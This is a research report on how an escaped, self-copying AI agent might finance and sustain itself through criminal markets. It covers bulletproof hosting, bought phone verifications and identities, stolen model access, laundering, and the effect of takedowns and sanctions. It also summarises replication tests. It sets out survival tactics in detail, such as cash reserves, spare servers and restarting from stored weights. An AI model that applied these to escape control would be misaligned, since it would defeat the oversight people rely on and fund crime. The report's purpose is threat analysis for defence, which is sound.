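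Brokers can supply borrowed or stolen identities in bulk. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* (2026) describes a man in Kyiv who managed up to 871 of them and at least three laptop farms. He also gave his clients access to American payments through money transfer companies, so they didn't have to open a US bank account in person.

The arrests have not ended the trade either. Fortune (2026) reports that at least nine American accomplices had gone to prison since the start of 2025. Yet the security company CrowdStrike identified 45 of these operations in March 2026, up from 33 a year earlier, though better detection could explain some of the increase. Researchers expected the Texas raids to have only a brief effect, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*.

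### What carries over to an AI

An AI agent could do much of what these North Korean workers do, and it would need many of the same helpers, whom it may find in the same way. Greig describes FBI findings that the workers recruit low-income Americans online for odd jobs such as hosting a laptop or sitting through an interview. The workers often claim to be Chinese, or Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. If helpers accept such stories from them, they might accept them from an AI agent too.

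Americans now appear on camera, give fingerprints and take urine tests for these workers, and the list of tasks is growing. An AI might fake a video call, but it would have to hire somebody for tasks that need a human body, such as giving fingerprints. It could avoid this by taking jobs with fewer checks, though those may pay less.

North Korea also has advantages that an escaped agent would lack. Kejia Wang travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet people involved in the scheme, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. The government can train workers for years and get through a month of poor earnings. The FBI says the workers have paid people to threaten companies in person. An agent with only a few weeks' rent saved would find it harder to recover from losing a helper.

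The Wang scheme also gives a rough idea of how much compute this kind of work could pay for. It earned about $50,000 per company. After the helpers' share, that left $43,000, enough to rent 24 processors for a month. The whole scheme's earnings could have kept about two copies of a very large model running for nearly four years, or roughly 130 agents at $1 an hour each. An AI could work faster than these programmers and hold more jobs at once, but each new job might require another identity and laptop in somebody's home.

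### Needing compute instead of cash

Most of the criminals described here wanted money they could spend in the ordinary economy. North Korean workers who receive cryptocurrency still need somebody to exchange it, because their government can't buy everything it wants with cryptocurrency. In October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned two Russians for this kind of work. Each allegedly handled about $3.5 million (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*).

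A rogue AI operation would not need to cash out its cryptocurrency if its suppliers accepted it as payment. It could pay a hosting company in bitcoin and leave the company to convert it through an exchange, so measures against cashing out would affect the operation only through its suppliers.

For many operations, getting coins may be the harder step. Most employers pay in ordinary money, and IC3's alert lists a request for cryptocurrency among the warning signs of a North Korean applicant. An agent that earned dollars from a normal job would need someone with a bank account to receive them and buy the coins, which is much the same kind of helper that cashing out requires. The agent could avoid needing this helper by working for clients who already use cryptocurrency or by stealing coins, as the Binance hackers did.

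The finding that hosting is easy to replace also applies only partly to a rogue AI operation. The $30 a month that Levchenko and colleagues reported paid for space on a web server. A spam shop needed at most a dedicated server, which cost no more than several hundred dollars. Renting 24 processors costs about 1,400 times as much as the web space. An agent that rents its model could run on the kind of cheap server that spammers easily replaced. But the supply of web hosting in 2010 is weak evidence of how many data centres would accept cryptocurrency from an operation that runs a very large model itself.

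## What crime-as-a-service markets sell, and at what price

Criminals sell most of what a rogue AI operation needs, often cheaply. A phone-verified account costs cents, a server whose host tolerates abuse costs about 50% more than an ordinary one, and stolen access to AI models costs less than the official price. AI chips may be an exception, because there is little sign that criminal hosts rent them out.

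### Accounts and identities

Most online platforms text a code to a new user's phone number. Companies with banks of SIM cards sell a way around this check by receiving the code on one of their own numbers and passing it to the buyer. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) describes the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications for over 500 platforms and 197 countries.

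The team found 17 sellers and focused on the ten with the most traffic. It calculates the index from four of them at a time, and records the sellers' prices and stock but not how much they sell. The table shows averages for the year to July 2025, from the university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025).

| Country | Price of one verification | Platform | Price of one verification |
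|---|---:|---|---:|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

Japanese and Australian phone numbers are expensive because of the cost of SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. Such rules can evidently raise prices a lot, but a buyer who doesn't need a Japanese number can get a British one for a fiftieth of the price.

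Some sellers are much more reliable than others. The researchers verified American Facebook accounts in 21% of attempts with one large seller and over 90% with another. Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Many platforms recognise and block virtual numbers, which businesses buy in bulk, but a number on a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. At the average American price, a working account costs about $1.24 from the first seller and 29 cents from the second if the buyer also pays for failed attempts.

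At the American price, an operation could spend $26 to verify a separate email account for each of 100 copies, so that the copies didn't all depend on one account. But a platform that learned to recognise one seller's numbers could still find every copy that had used them.

We can infer little from these prices about bank accounts, which require proof of identity, or about large cloud accounts. A social network loses almost nothing by admitting a fake user, but a cloud company that bills after use would lose $1,440 if a fake customer ran 24 processors for a day and didn't pay. The cloud company therefore has its own reasons to check new customers and limit their spending. The 12-cent Amazon verification doesn't come with the valid payment method that Amazon Web Services requires.

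Criminals also sell stronger identities, at much higher prices. The security company Kasada found a seller offering an invented Canadian identity, with a supposedly unused social insurance number, for about $200. For another $200, the seller would add a SIM card, identity verification through a postal service, and a physical bank card sent to a drop address. The $400 total is 4,000 times the price of a British phone verification but less than the cost of seven hours on 24 processors, so an operation that could afford the processors could afford the identity. It would still need somebody to collect the card, and the bank could close the account if the payments looked suspicious. The seller may also have exaggerated what the identity could do.

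### Servers that tolerate abuse

The most detailed evidence on bulletproof hosting comes from MaxiDed, a company that Dutch and Thai police shut down in May 2018. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders et al., 2019) analyses its seized database, which covers seven years of orders, prices and payments from 6,782 paying customers.

MaxiDed, which had no network of its own, ran a marketplace where 14 outside merchants advertised servers belonging to ordinary hosting companies, and it kept 20% of each sale. After a customer paid, the merchant rented the server from the hosting company, usually without disclosing the resale. The servers came from 394 legitimate companies. Fifteen of these supplied half of the abuse-tolerant servers MaxiDed sold, but the merchants could have switched to hundreds of others.

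Bulletproof hosting cost less at MaxiDed than researchers had generally expected. The median dedicated server was $146 a month if it allowed abuse and $95 if it didn't, a difference of 54%. For virtual servers, which share a physical machine with others, the prices were $35 and $25, a difference of 40%. The 50% surcharge in this report's earlier examples is realistic for many uses, but the riskiest uses cost more.

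| Riskiest activity allowed | Median monthly price | Median payment period | Shut down early | Median days lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No abuse | $50 | 91 days | 16% | 10 |
| File sharing, streaming, adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18% | 23 |
| Hiding traffic, sharing large files | $55 | 90 days | 23% | 28 |
| Spam tools, gambling, fake pharmacies | $108 | 61 days | 20% | 13 |
| Scanning the internet | $164 | 46 days | 15% | 3 |
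| Faking the source of traffic | $174 | 31 days | 19% | 6 |

MaxiDed gave no refunds when a hosting company closed a server early, so customers with riskier activities paid for shorter periods. Yet about four in five servers lasted at least as long as the customer had paid for. If every server in the last row had a 31-day lease, the 19% closed early would imply a closure risk of about 0.7% a day. The earlier example of an operation that copies itself assumed 5% a day. At 0.7%, a copy would last nearly five months on average instead of 20 days. But these hosting companies were mostly reacting to complaints, and a rogue AI operation might have investigators searching for it.

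An operation's costs would depend on how much trouble it caused. The copy in the earlier example, which earned $3,440 a day, could afford a 40 to 54% markup on its processors. It could not afford 3.5 times the normal price, the ratio of the last row's price to the first row's, because its daily bill would be $5,040.

Customers never bought 80% of the abuse-tolerant server packages that MaxiDed offered. Competition kept prices low, and the company made only about $280,000 in seven years, before paying for staff and offices. Noroozian and colleagues suggest that even a small rise in costs could make such a business unprofitable. However, MaxiDed's owners also used its servers for a file-sharing business that made over $4 million, so they might have kept the hosting business going at a loss.

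Operators still rent from resellers of large mainstream providers and often change network addresses, according to Censys' *Hiding in Plain Sight*. *A Bulletproof Business?* (Ricaldi, Kyurkchiev and Pekaric, 2026) used software to classify 1.1 million messages posted between January 2023 and March 2025 in 167 criminal communities on the messaging app Telegram. The software labelled about 207,000 as advertisements for servers, mail systems and similar services, and 38% of these described the service as bulletproof. The busiest advertiser posted only 3.4% of the total, though half of all the advertisements appeared in one community.

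These figures are approximate, because 16 to 22% of the advertisements the researchers checked by hand turned out to be something else. An advertiser's claim that a server is bulletproof doesn't show how long it would stay online after complaints.

### Whether criminal hosts rent AI chips

Ricaldi and colleagues initially listed 48 types of advertised criminal infrastructure, and none was for AI chips. This is weak evidence, because the list came from a sample of 500 messages that could easily have missed a rare product, and the market may have changed since March 2025. But demand may also be low, since Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that cybercriminals generally lack the money and compute to use the most advanced AI systems.

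The cost would also be large for a business like MaxiDed. At the rate used earlier, 24 processors cost about $526,000 a year. With a markup of 40 to 54%, one customer renting them would have paid slightly more than the $733,000 MaxiDed took from all its customers in its best year.

A criminal host wouldn't have to buy the processors, because a merchant could take the customer's money and rent them from a legitimate company, as MaxiDed's merchants did with ordinary servers. The merchant would have to find a company willing to rent out eight-processor servers at about $14,400 a month each, and fewer companies do that than rent out $95 servers. The operation would still depend on a legitimate data centre, but its operator would know only the merchant.

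The operation wouldn't need the merchant if a legitimate company asked few questions, as one did in the example from the 2024 debate. A server that only runs a model sends out no spam or attacks, so outsiders have little reason to complain about it. Bulletproof hosting is therefore probably most useful if the operation's servers attack other people's machines, or once legitimate companies start checking customers properly.

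### How guarantee marketplaces replace trust

Criminal markets have their own substitutes for courts. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026) studied 491 threads on a Russian-language forum about crypters, software that hides malware from antivirus programs. The forum urges buyers to pay through a guarantor, who holds the money in escrow and settles any dispute. Moderators also close the threads of suspect sellers and reopen them only after the sellers pay a deposit, typically $500 to $1,500.

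Guarantee marketplaces use deposits on a much larger scale. In RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, Tom Robinson describes networks of Chinese-language Telegram groups in which thousands of merchants sell stolen data, SIM cards, online accounts and money laundering, mostly to scammers. Each merchant leaves a deposit with the marketplace, which can use it to compensate customers if the merchant doesn't deliver. Customers pay in USDT, Tether's dollar stablecoin.

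The largest of these markets, Huione Guarantee, handled at least $31 billion between 2021 and its closure in 2025, over 140 times as much as Silk Road, the best-known early dark-web market. The analysis firm Elliptic had put the figure at $24 billion in January 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). One successor handled $14.6 billion, and another has handled $21 billion so far and still handles about $35 million a day. These totals cover all payments, so the amount of money laundered could be much smaller. Still, the daily rent for 24 processors is about 1/24,000 of that $35 million, so a rogue AI operation would be a very small customer.

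A rogue AI operation might need these markets mainly to turn bank money into cryptocurrency. If it paid a launderer, it would not have to recruit money mules itself, though a mule could still tell police about the launderer.

A seller's deposit protects a customer only if it is larger than what the seller could gain by cheating. A $1,500 deposit would cover about one day's rent for 24 processors. A seller who took a month's rent in advance and disappeared would gain $43,000 and lose $1,500. Paying through a guarantor is safer, but police may seize the money. When police closed Silk Road in October 2013, its users lost millions of dollars in bitcoin that the site held in escrow, according to *Updating Escrow Demystifying the CDM multisig process*.

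RUSI points out that the big guarantee marketplaces all depend on Telegram and Tether. Tether can freeze coins and Telegram can close groups, so this illegal market has two chokepoints of its own. These chokepoints work only if the companies act, and Telegram has said it no longer prohibits guarantee marketplaces.

### Stolen and resold model access

An agent that rents its model may be able to buy stolen access to one. Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the word "LLMjacking" in 2024 for the unauthorised use of AI models that somebody else pays for. Thieves get in with stolen passwords and access keys, or through servers their owners left open to the internet. Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, describes how isolated thefts grew in less than two years into a trade with its own marketplace.

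The best-known figures measure different things. Sysdig's 2024 estimate that a victim could lose $46,000 a day is a modelled worst case. Its report *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* found ten times as many illicit model requests in July 2024. Sysdig also said that middlemen were handling billions of stolen tokens by 2025. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026 on decoy servers that their company, Pillar Security, had set up. Their count measures attempts and is little guide to how much access criminals stole from real victims.

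Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports that the thieves' marketplace sold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40 to 60% below the official price. An agent that would normally spend $75 a day on model output would pay $30 to $45 there. The blogging agent described earlier earned about $29 a day, so at that level of use it would nearly have broken even with the largest discount.

Other access costs nothing. Sysdig cites researchers who found about 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a program for using AI models on one's own hardware. Many probably run small models, since people use Ollama on ordinary computers. Zenity Labs caught three operators using its decoy servers as free computing power for their own AI tools.

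It is unclear how long stolen access usually lasts. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes sellers who supply software that checks whether stolen logins still work, which suggests that many soon stop working. A thief who runs up a $46,000 bill in a day is likely to be noticed quickly, but an agent that spends $75 a day might last much longer in a large company's account. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) reports that sophisticated criminals now collect AI access keys on a large scale, so supply may be growing.

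Buyers also can't be sure which model they are getting. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 unofficial resellers of model access, which may or may not have stolen it. Fifteen had operators who gave no verifiable identity, and four had closed before the paper was finished. Of 24 models tested from three of the resellers, 11 failed a check of whether they were the advertised model. On a set of medical exam questions, one Google model got 84% right through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

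If a supplier provides a worse model than promised, a human buyer has wasted some money, but an agent running on it also becomes less capable at everything, including noticing the problem. The agent could test a new supplier with questions it already had the answers to, but the supplier might switch models later.

### Cheating and exposure

On the forum that Jeannot and colleagues studied, experienced members thought most sellers of antivirus-evading software were scammers or did poor work. One-off buyers were most at risk, because regular customers had suppliers they trusted. A new rogue AI operation would start without trusted suppliers.

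A rogue AI operation could find honest sellers by placing small trial orders. If 60% of sellers cheat, trying five of them gives a 92% chance of finding at least one who doesn't, and at $100 an order this costs $500. But a dishonest seller may deliver a small order properly and wait for a bigger one.

Suppliers can also exploit customers without disappearing. MaxiDed asked one customer for a $300 "abuse fee" to switch a suspended server back on. The fee was about twice the median monthly rent for a dedicated server that allowed abuse. The customer complained about the price but had nobody to appeal to. According to Trend Micro's *The Hacker Infrastructure and Underground Hosting*, some bulletproof hosts promise no minimum level of service, while others refund customers if a server stops working within a set number of days.

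The greater danger may be that police are already watching the supplier. Dutch police had a wiretap on MaxiDed's main server for over two years before they shut the business down, and customers kept buying. If ten copies of an agent had bought servers there under ten names, the merchants could have placed the servers with ten legitimate companies, none of which would have seen a connection. But MaxiDed's database would have held all ten orders, along with the payments and any requests for help. Buying from one criminal host can therefore make the copies easier to link, even when their servers are far apart.

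Using several suppliers reduces this risk, but many of them depend on the same kinds of legitimate firm. Sellers of phone verifications need numbers from phone companies, and sellers of stolen model access need the AI companies to keep answering requests. Stricter checks at these firms would probably raise an operation's prices and interrupt it more often.

### An AI buyer compared with an anonymous human

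Many sellers would never find out that a customer was an AI. Jeannot and colleagues describe sellers who take orders through Telegram bots, accept cryptocurrency and offer little or no human support. Neither an AI nor an anonymous human can sue such a seller, and both start without a reputation. An AI may even shop better than a human, because it can compare hundreds of offers in several languages and place trial orders without getting bored.

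Sellers who found out that a customer was a rogue AI might refuse to deal with it, particularly if rogue AI operations attracted a lot of police attention. The Hacker News notes that Huione banned trade connected with human trafficking, firearms and terrorism. But such bans may be a weak barrier, since RUSI found merchants on guarantee marketplaces selling electrified shackles of the kind scam compounds use on trafficked workers.

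A supplier's failure is a bigger problem for an AI than for a human criminal, who can look for another server from a laptop. An agent that loses its only server stops running, so it can't look for a replacement or complain to a guarantor, and would need a spare in advance. A second set of 24 processors would double its bill to $2,880 a day, though a cheaper model on a separate server might keep it running while it looked for new hardware.

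The agent also has more to lose to a dishonest host, who could copy its files and wallet key from the server, then take its money or run a copy of it for profit. Protected hardware would reduce this risk but may not be available through a chain of anonymous resellers. The agent could instead keep most of its money in a wallet whose key is on another server, but it would then have to trust a second host.

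## What happened when authorities closed a chokepoint

Police, card networks and governments have closed many of the services that online criminals depend on, and researchers have sometimes measured the effects. Cutting off card payments did lasting damage when somebody kept pursuing the sellers. Seizing domain names usually reduced crime for a few weeks, and one sanctioned hosting company was moving to a new network within three weeks. All of this evidence comes from businesses run by people, and some of what stopped those people would not stop software.

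### Card payments

Levchenko and colleagues found that three banks collected the money for over 95% of spam-advertised goods, which suggested that the shops would struggle without those banks. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues tested this in *Priceless* (2012), when brand owners began to complain about the shops' bank accounts. They followed 40 sales organisations for over two years, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling pirated software. They attempted 676 purchases, 429 of which went through, and the card issuers identified the bank and account that received each payment.

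A complaint starts with an undercover purchase. The brand owner sends the evidence to the card network, which traces the seller's bank and tells it to act or face fines. McCoy and colleagues obtained data on about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days.

Most sellers then found another bank. The researchers' next purchase went through a different bank after 69% of the account closures that followed a complaint, compared with 45% of closures without one. They could buy nothing more from the seller after 21% of closures that followed a complaint, barely above the 18% for closures without one, which suggests that complaints mostly led sellers to change banks.

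Pirated software was the exception. In November 2011 one large software company began complaining about every organisation that sold pirated copies of its products, and about each new account they opened. Even banks that specialised in risky customers then had little reason to accept these sellers. Within weeks a forum member wrote that all the programmes selling pirated software had closed, but at least two survived by dropping that company's products, since only a brand's owner could complain about its sale. The campaign may not have been the only cause of the closures, because a Latvian bank that some of the sellers used also got into trouble that month.

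Moving to another bank was expensive. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller that lost its account could also lose this money, which in many cases exceeded $1 million. Some pharmacies tried to screen out undercover buyers by asking new customers for photo ID, but this also drove away real customers. One person who advertised for such a pharmacy complained that only about 10% of orders were completed. McCoy (2016) later described payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers.

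Operations that switched to another means of payment also lost customers. PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, which are websites that sell attacks on other sites. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, cites a finding that only 11% of one large booter's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin. That booter probably stayed profitable anyway. A rogue AI operation that lost its card payments might keep running on cryptocurrency, but with far fewer customers.

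### Domain names and attack services

The effects of a takedown are best measured for booters, because their attacks leave traces. Collier and colleagues counted attacks from 2014 to 2019 using decoy servers that attackers mistook for machines they could use. They checked these counts against the running totals that booters publish on their websites. They fitted a statistical model of the usual trend and seasonal pattern, and measured how far attacks fell below it. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, used much the same method for two later waves of seizures, and also recorded visits to the seized websites.

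| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Where activity moved |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | A smaller forum and chat channels |
| Police close Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | Other booters |
| FBI seizes 15 domain names and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | Mostly one large surviving booter |
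| FBI seizes 49 domain names, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks | New, smaller booters |
| US authorities seize 13 more, May 2023 | No clear fall | – | The same booters under new names |

Collier and colleagues found the drops first and then matched them to events, so some matches could be coincidences. Attacks also tend to decrease around Christmas, which may explain part of the December 2022 drop. But differences between countries suggest that the takedowns had an effect. The December 2018 seizures made no clear difference to attacks on France, which has its own French-language booters. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led it.

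The December 2022 seizures took about half of all working booters offline. Of the 48 affected, 23 never came back. The other 25 returned in a median of 19 hours, usually under a similar name, but the new sites attracted 80 to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones. Attack numbers recovered anyway, as other booters took over the business.

The operators who stayed were better prepared for the next wave. All 11 booters that the authorities seized in May 2023 returned, in a median of 42 hours. The median time between registering a new domain name and having a working site fell from eight hours in the first wave to two in the second. Some operators buy spare names in advance. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) describes a booter that lost its domain in 2018 and, three days later, was again among the world's million most visited sites, under a name it had registered before the seizure.

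The booters also became less dependent on American companies. One registrar sold 82% of the domain names in the first wave but 54% in the second, and the share of names registered in the United States fell from 88% to 69%. This supports the earlier finding that a registrar can have a large market share and still be easy to replace.

### Hosting companies under sanctions

In 2025 governments sanctioned several bulletproof hosts. American sanctions freeze a company's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. The US Treasury started with Zservers, which it accused of helping ransomware groups such as LockBit. Nearly five months later it sanctioned Aeza Group, according to The Hacker News (2025).

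Aeza responded quickly after the Treasury announced the sanctions on 1 July. On 10 July a new network appeared under another company's name, and by 20 July the security company Silent Push could see blocks of Aeza's internet addresses moving to it. Because whole blocks moved, some customers may have kept the same server and even the same address.

The Record reports that the United States and Britain sanctioned the company behind the new network in November and called it a front for Aeza. The authorities took over four months to answer a move that Aeza made in about three weeks. Aeza could also keep operating in Europe because, as VSquare points out, the EU had still not sanctioned it.

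The owners of another host, Stark Industries, transferred much of its address space to a new firm before EU sanctions took effect. Krebs on Security's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) reports that the owners had about 12 days' warning because journalists had found out that the EU was going to sanction them.

The UK and its allies sanctioned Media Land in November 2025. The National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025) quotes a British police official who expected the sanctions to limit criminals' ability to plan and profit from attacks. One of the agencies involved made this prediction on the day of the announcement.

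Address records show where a host's servers are connected, but not how many customers it lost or whether its suppliers started charging more. Sanctions may therefore have hurt these companies more than their quick moves suggest. Sanctions might also work better against a host that rents out AI processors, because it would have to keep buying expensive hardware from a few manufacturers. A new company name would not help much if those manufacturers checked who owned the company.

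### LockBit and ransom payments

In February 2024, police from ten countries seized servers used by LockBit, then the most active ransomware group in the world. They also froze cryptocurrency accounts and took over the website where LockBit published stolen files. They then used the website to embarrass the group, showing that it had kept data from victims who had paid to have it deleted and, in May, naming its alleged leader.

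LockBit was back online within a week of its takedown, as Vu and colleagues note, but it had lost much of its business. It depended on affiliates, independent hackers who carried out the attacks and shared the ransoms. Britain's National Crime Agency had identified 194 affiliates before the takedown and counted 69 active ones by May. Many of the others could work for rival groups.

Ransom payments fell too. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024, 35% less. Its estimate for 2025 was about $820 million, although the gangs claimed many more victims that year. LockBit's troubles can explain only part of this. Another leading group, BlackCat, shut down in March 2024 after apparently cheating an affiliate out of a share of a $22 million ransom, and more victims were refusing to pay. Still, total payments had not returned to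 their earlier level almost two years later, while booter attacks recovered within weeks.

### Guarantee markets and frozen coins

Huione Guarantee, the largest of the criminal marketplaces that hold deposits from sellers, closed in May 2025. FinCEN had just proposed cutting its parent company off from the American banking system, and Telegram then removed thousands of channels that the market needed to operate. Its merchants could still move to rival markets. According to RUSI, two rivals have handled about $35.6 billion in total, compared with about $31 billion for Huione, though some of the rivals' trade may predate the closure.

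Freezing stablecoins takes money away instead of closing a place of business. In the Binance theft of October 2026, the hackers moved most of the $6.36 billion in about 20 minutes. Tether froze $971 million of its coins 37 minutes after the main transfers, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown.

Nearly all of the freezing evidently happened in the first day or so. The Korea Times' *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest* (2026) reports that by the next day Tether had frozen nearly $1.57 billion, and Binance put the total from all its partners at about $3 billion. *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto* (Sinkewicz, 2026) puts the total at over $2.7 billion on 12 November. Ten days later it was $2.85 billion, or 45% of the stolen assets. These figures may not all count the same assets.

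Another $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack on 22 November. The thieves had moved the remaining amount, about $1.16 billion or 18% of the haul, further, or investigators could no longer trace it.

A rogue AI operation might escape a freeze more easily than thieves with a billion dollars, because selling that much at once moves the price. An operation holding a month's rent in stablecoins could exchange it for bitcoin within seconds, far less than thirty-seven minutes. But if an issuer did freeze its balance, the operation would lose the money permanently unless the issuer reversed the freeze, whereas a booter that loses its domain name can buy another.

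### Why some closures lasted longer

The effect of a closure seems to depend mainly on how long it takes to get a replacement and how long the replacement lasts. The two waves of booter seizures were 142 days apart, and the booters in the second wave were offline for a median of 42 hours. At that pace, a booter loses about 1% of its working time. If a seller of pirated software needed three weeks to open a new bank account and lost each account after four weeks, it would be unable to take card payments 43% of the time.

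To do the same to a booter, police would have to seize its new domain name a little over two days after each return. Gathering evidence and getting court orders takes much longer. A company that makes undercover purchases and complains to a card network has less to prove, and each purchase costs only a few tens of dollars.

A closure's effect also depends on how much of the market it covers. The December 2018 seizures involved fewer domain names than those of December 2022, but their effect lasted longer. They closed two of the three largest booters, whereas in 2022 the two largest, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, stayed open. Closing the forum's booter section had the longest-lasting effect, probably because it made every booter harder to find.

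A rogue AI operation could replace an email address or a cheap web server within hours, so closing these would achieve little. It would take longer to replace a bank account in somebody else's name, and perhaps also a group of 24 processors from a host that asks few questions. But closing one of these would probably just make the operation move. To do more, somebody would have to find its next account or host within weeks and close that as well.

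### Fear and reputation

Some of these takedowns worked because they changed people's minds. After the seizures of December 2022, one message on a booter's chat channel called its income "risky and unsustainable". One operator offered the booter's source code for sale, and another looked for freelance programming work. Takedowns wouldn't deter autonomous software in this way, because it doesn't fear prison and has no safer career to return to.

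Fear of prison may have deterred human operators less than one might expect. Collier and colleagues found no consistent effect when courts sentenced booter operators. Attacks fell by 24% for three weeks after one sentencing and by 40% for eight weeks around another, though other events may also have disrupted the market around the time of the second. Both falls varied a lot between countries, and no clear drop followed other sentences. An arrest does more by stopping that operator from opening a new site the next day than by deterring others. Stopping an AI operation in the same way would require deleting every running copy, along with any stored weights and wallet keys that could restart it.

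An agent might still respond to risk without fearing it. If it chose its work by expected profit, a higher chance of losing its servers could make honest work more attractive. This depends on the agent's goals and on whether it estimates the risk correctly.

Automated systems can keep ordering from a supplier after it has closed. Months after the first seizures, one customer's software was still sending about 500 orders a day to a booter that the FBI had closed, and it continued for around six weeks. Vu and colleagues think the customer was probably a reseller. A capable agent should do better than a simple script, but an operation with hundreds of automatic payments could easily overlook a few that go to closed suppliers.

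Loss of reputation hurts a business that needs customers to recognise it. The booters that returned under new names lost most of their visitors, and LockBit lost most of its affiliates. A rogue AI operation that sold attacks or ransomware would be just as exposed. One that did translations under invented names would lose only the ratings attached to a name and could start again under another, though it might earn less until it had new ratings.

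The operation's human suppliers, such as hosts, launderers and people who lend out their bank accounts, have something to lose, so threats would still deter them even if the agent could not be deterred. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning British users who searched for booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee, that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while those on American targets kept rising. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. Similar warnings might deter people who would otherwise rent their identity to an agent.

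The agency later set up fake booters, which drew in customers and then showed them a warning. Fake suppliers could also be a problem for an AI operation. If the police ran some of the hosts that don't vet their customers, an agent would have to spend time and money checking them all, and might still hand its files to the police. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) argues that the aim should be a market that never feels stable. Instability may not bother an agent as it would a person, but the agent would still have to spend time and money dealing with it.

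### Paying rent through an interruption

Human criminals can often wait. The Binance thieves left billions of dollars untouched for weeks, which they could do because keeping money in a wallet is free. A booter operator whose site is down can live on savings or find other work. An agent that runs on rented processors has to keep paying the rent to stay running, which comes to $1,440 a day for the 24 processors in the earlier examples.

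Suppose such an agent keeps its servers but can't get paid for two weeks. It normally takes in $3,440 a day, so it loses about $48,000 that it would have spent on growing. That is nearly enough to set up two new copies at $25,000 each.

The agent could save money to protect itself against interruptions, but this would slow its growth. It would need about $60,000 for each copy to survive six weeks without income. In the earlier example, an operation that spent all its profits on new copies grew by about 3% a day. If it also had to set aside $60,000 for each additional copy, and the savings of any copy that police shut down passed to the others, it would grow by just under 1% a day. It would then double in size in eleven weeks instead of a little over three.

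An agent that has paid its host three months' rent in advance can keep running if somebody freezes its wallet, but it may lose that money if the host closes its account. An agent that pays by the hour risks less money with each host, but it could be offline an hour after its wallet is frozen.

The agent could also shut down and wait, as a gang would, leaving a small program or a human helper to restart it from stored weights once there is a new way to get paid. But the program or the helper could expose the operation. By the time the agent restarted, it would have lost its customers, and its accounts might have lapsed.

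These problems are much smaller for an agent that uses a cheap shared model. At $1 an hour, six weeks without income would cost it about $1,000. It could also cut its bill to almost nothing by sending fewer requests, which an agent renting whole processors can't do. Interruptions are therefore most dangerous to operations that run the largest models on private hardware, particularly if they put all their money into growth. A small, cheap agent could probably wait as long as a human criminal can, if the company supplying its model didn't close its account.

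## What tests of AI systems show

Researchers have tested AI agents on tasks a rogue AI operation would have to do, such as renting a server, passing an identity check, copying itself to another machine and earning money. They mostly use practice versions of real services, because an agent tested on a real bank could harm people. Each test covers only some of these tasks, and agents do much better on some than on others.

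### Renting servers and passing identity checks

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *RepliBench*, a broad test of the abilities an AI agent would need to spread across the internet by itself. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues identified these as getting the agent's weights out of a guarded system, obtaining money and computing power, installing itself on new machines, and keeping control of them. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 families to test these abilities and ran five leading models on the tasks.

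The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of nine. This measure is generous because it allows ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time will succeed at least once in ten attempts about half the time. An agent that had to pass five such stages, with ten attempts at each, would complete all five about 3% of the time.

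In one task described in AISI's *RepliBench* announcement, the agent signs up for an Amazon Web Services account, and the test simulates the confirmation email and text message. Models were good at this kind of work and could navigate a cloud company's website, choose a server of the right size and send cryptocurrency. A real sign-up would also require a valid payment method.

The models also had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money, but all of them failed the mock know-your-customer check, which required a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity card. The models often drew crude cards out of simple shapes. Like the spam shops and password thieves described earlier, AI agents in 2025 could get servers easily but struggled with anything that required a person's identity.

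Scores rose quickly over the following months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on these less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The best models were still better at getting money and computing power than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no model try to copy itself without being told to.

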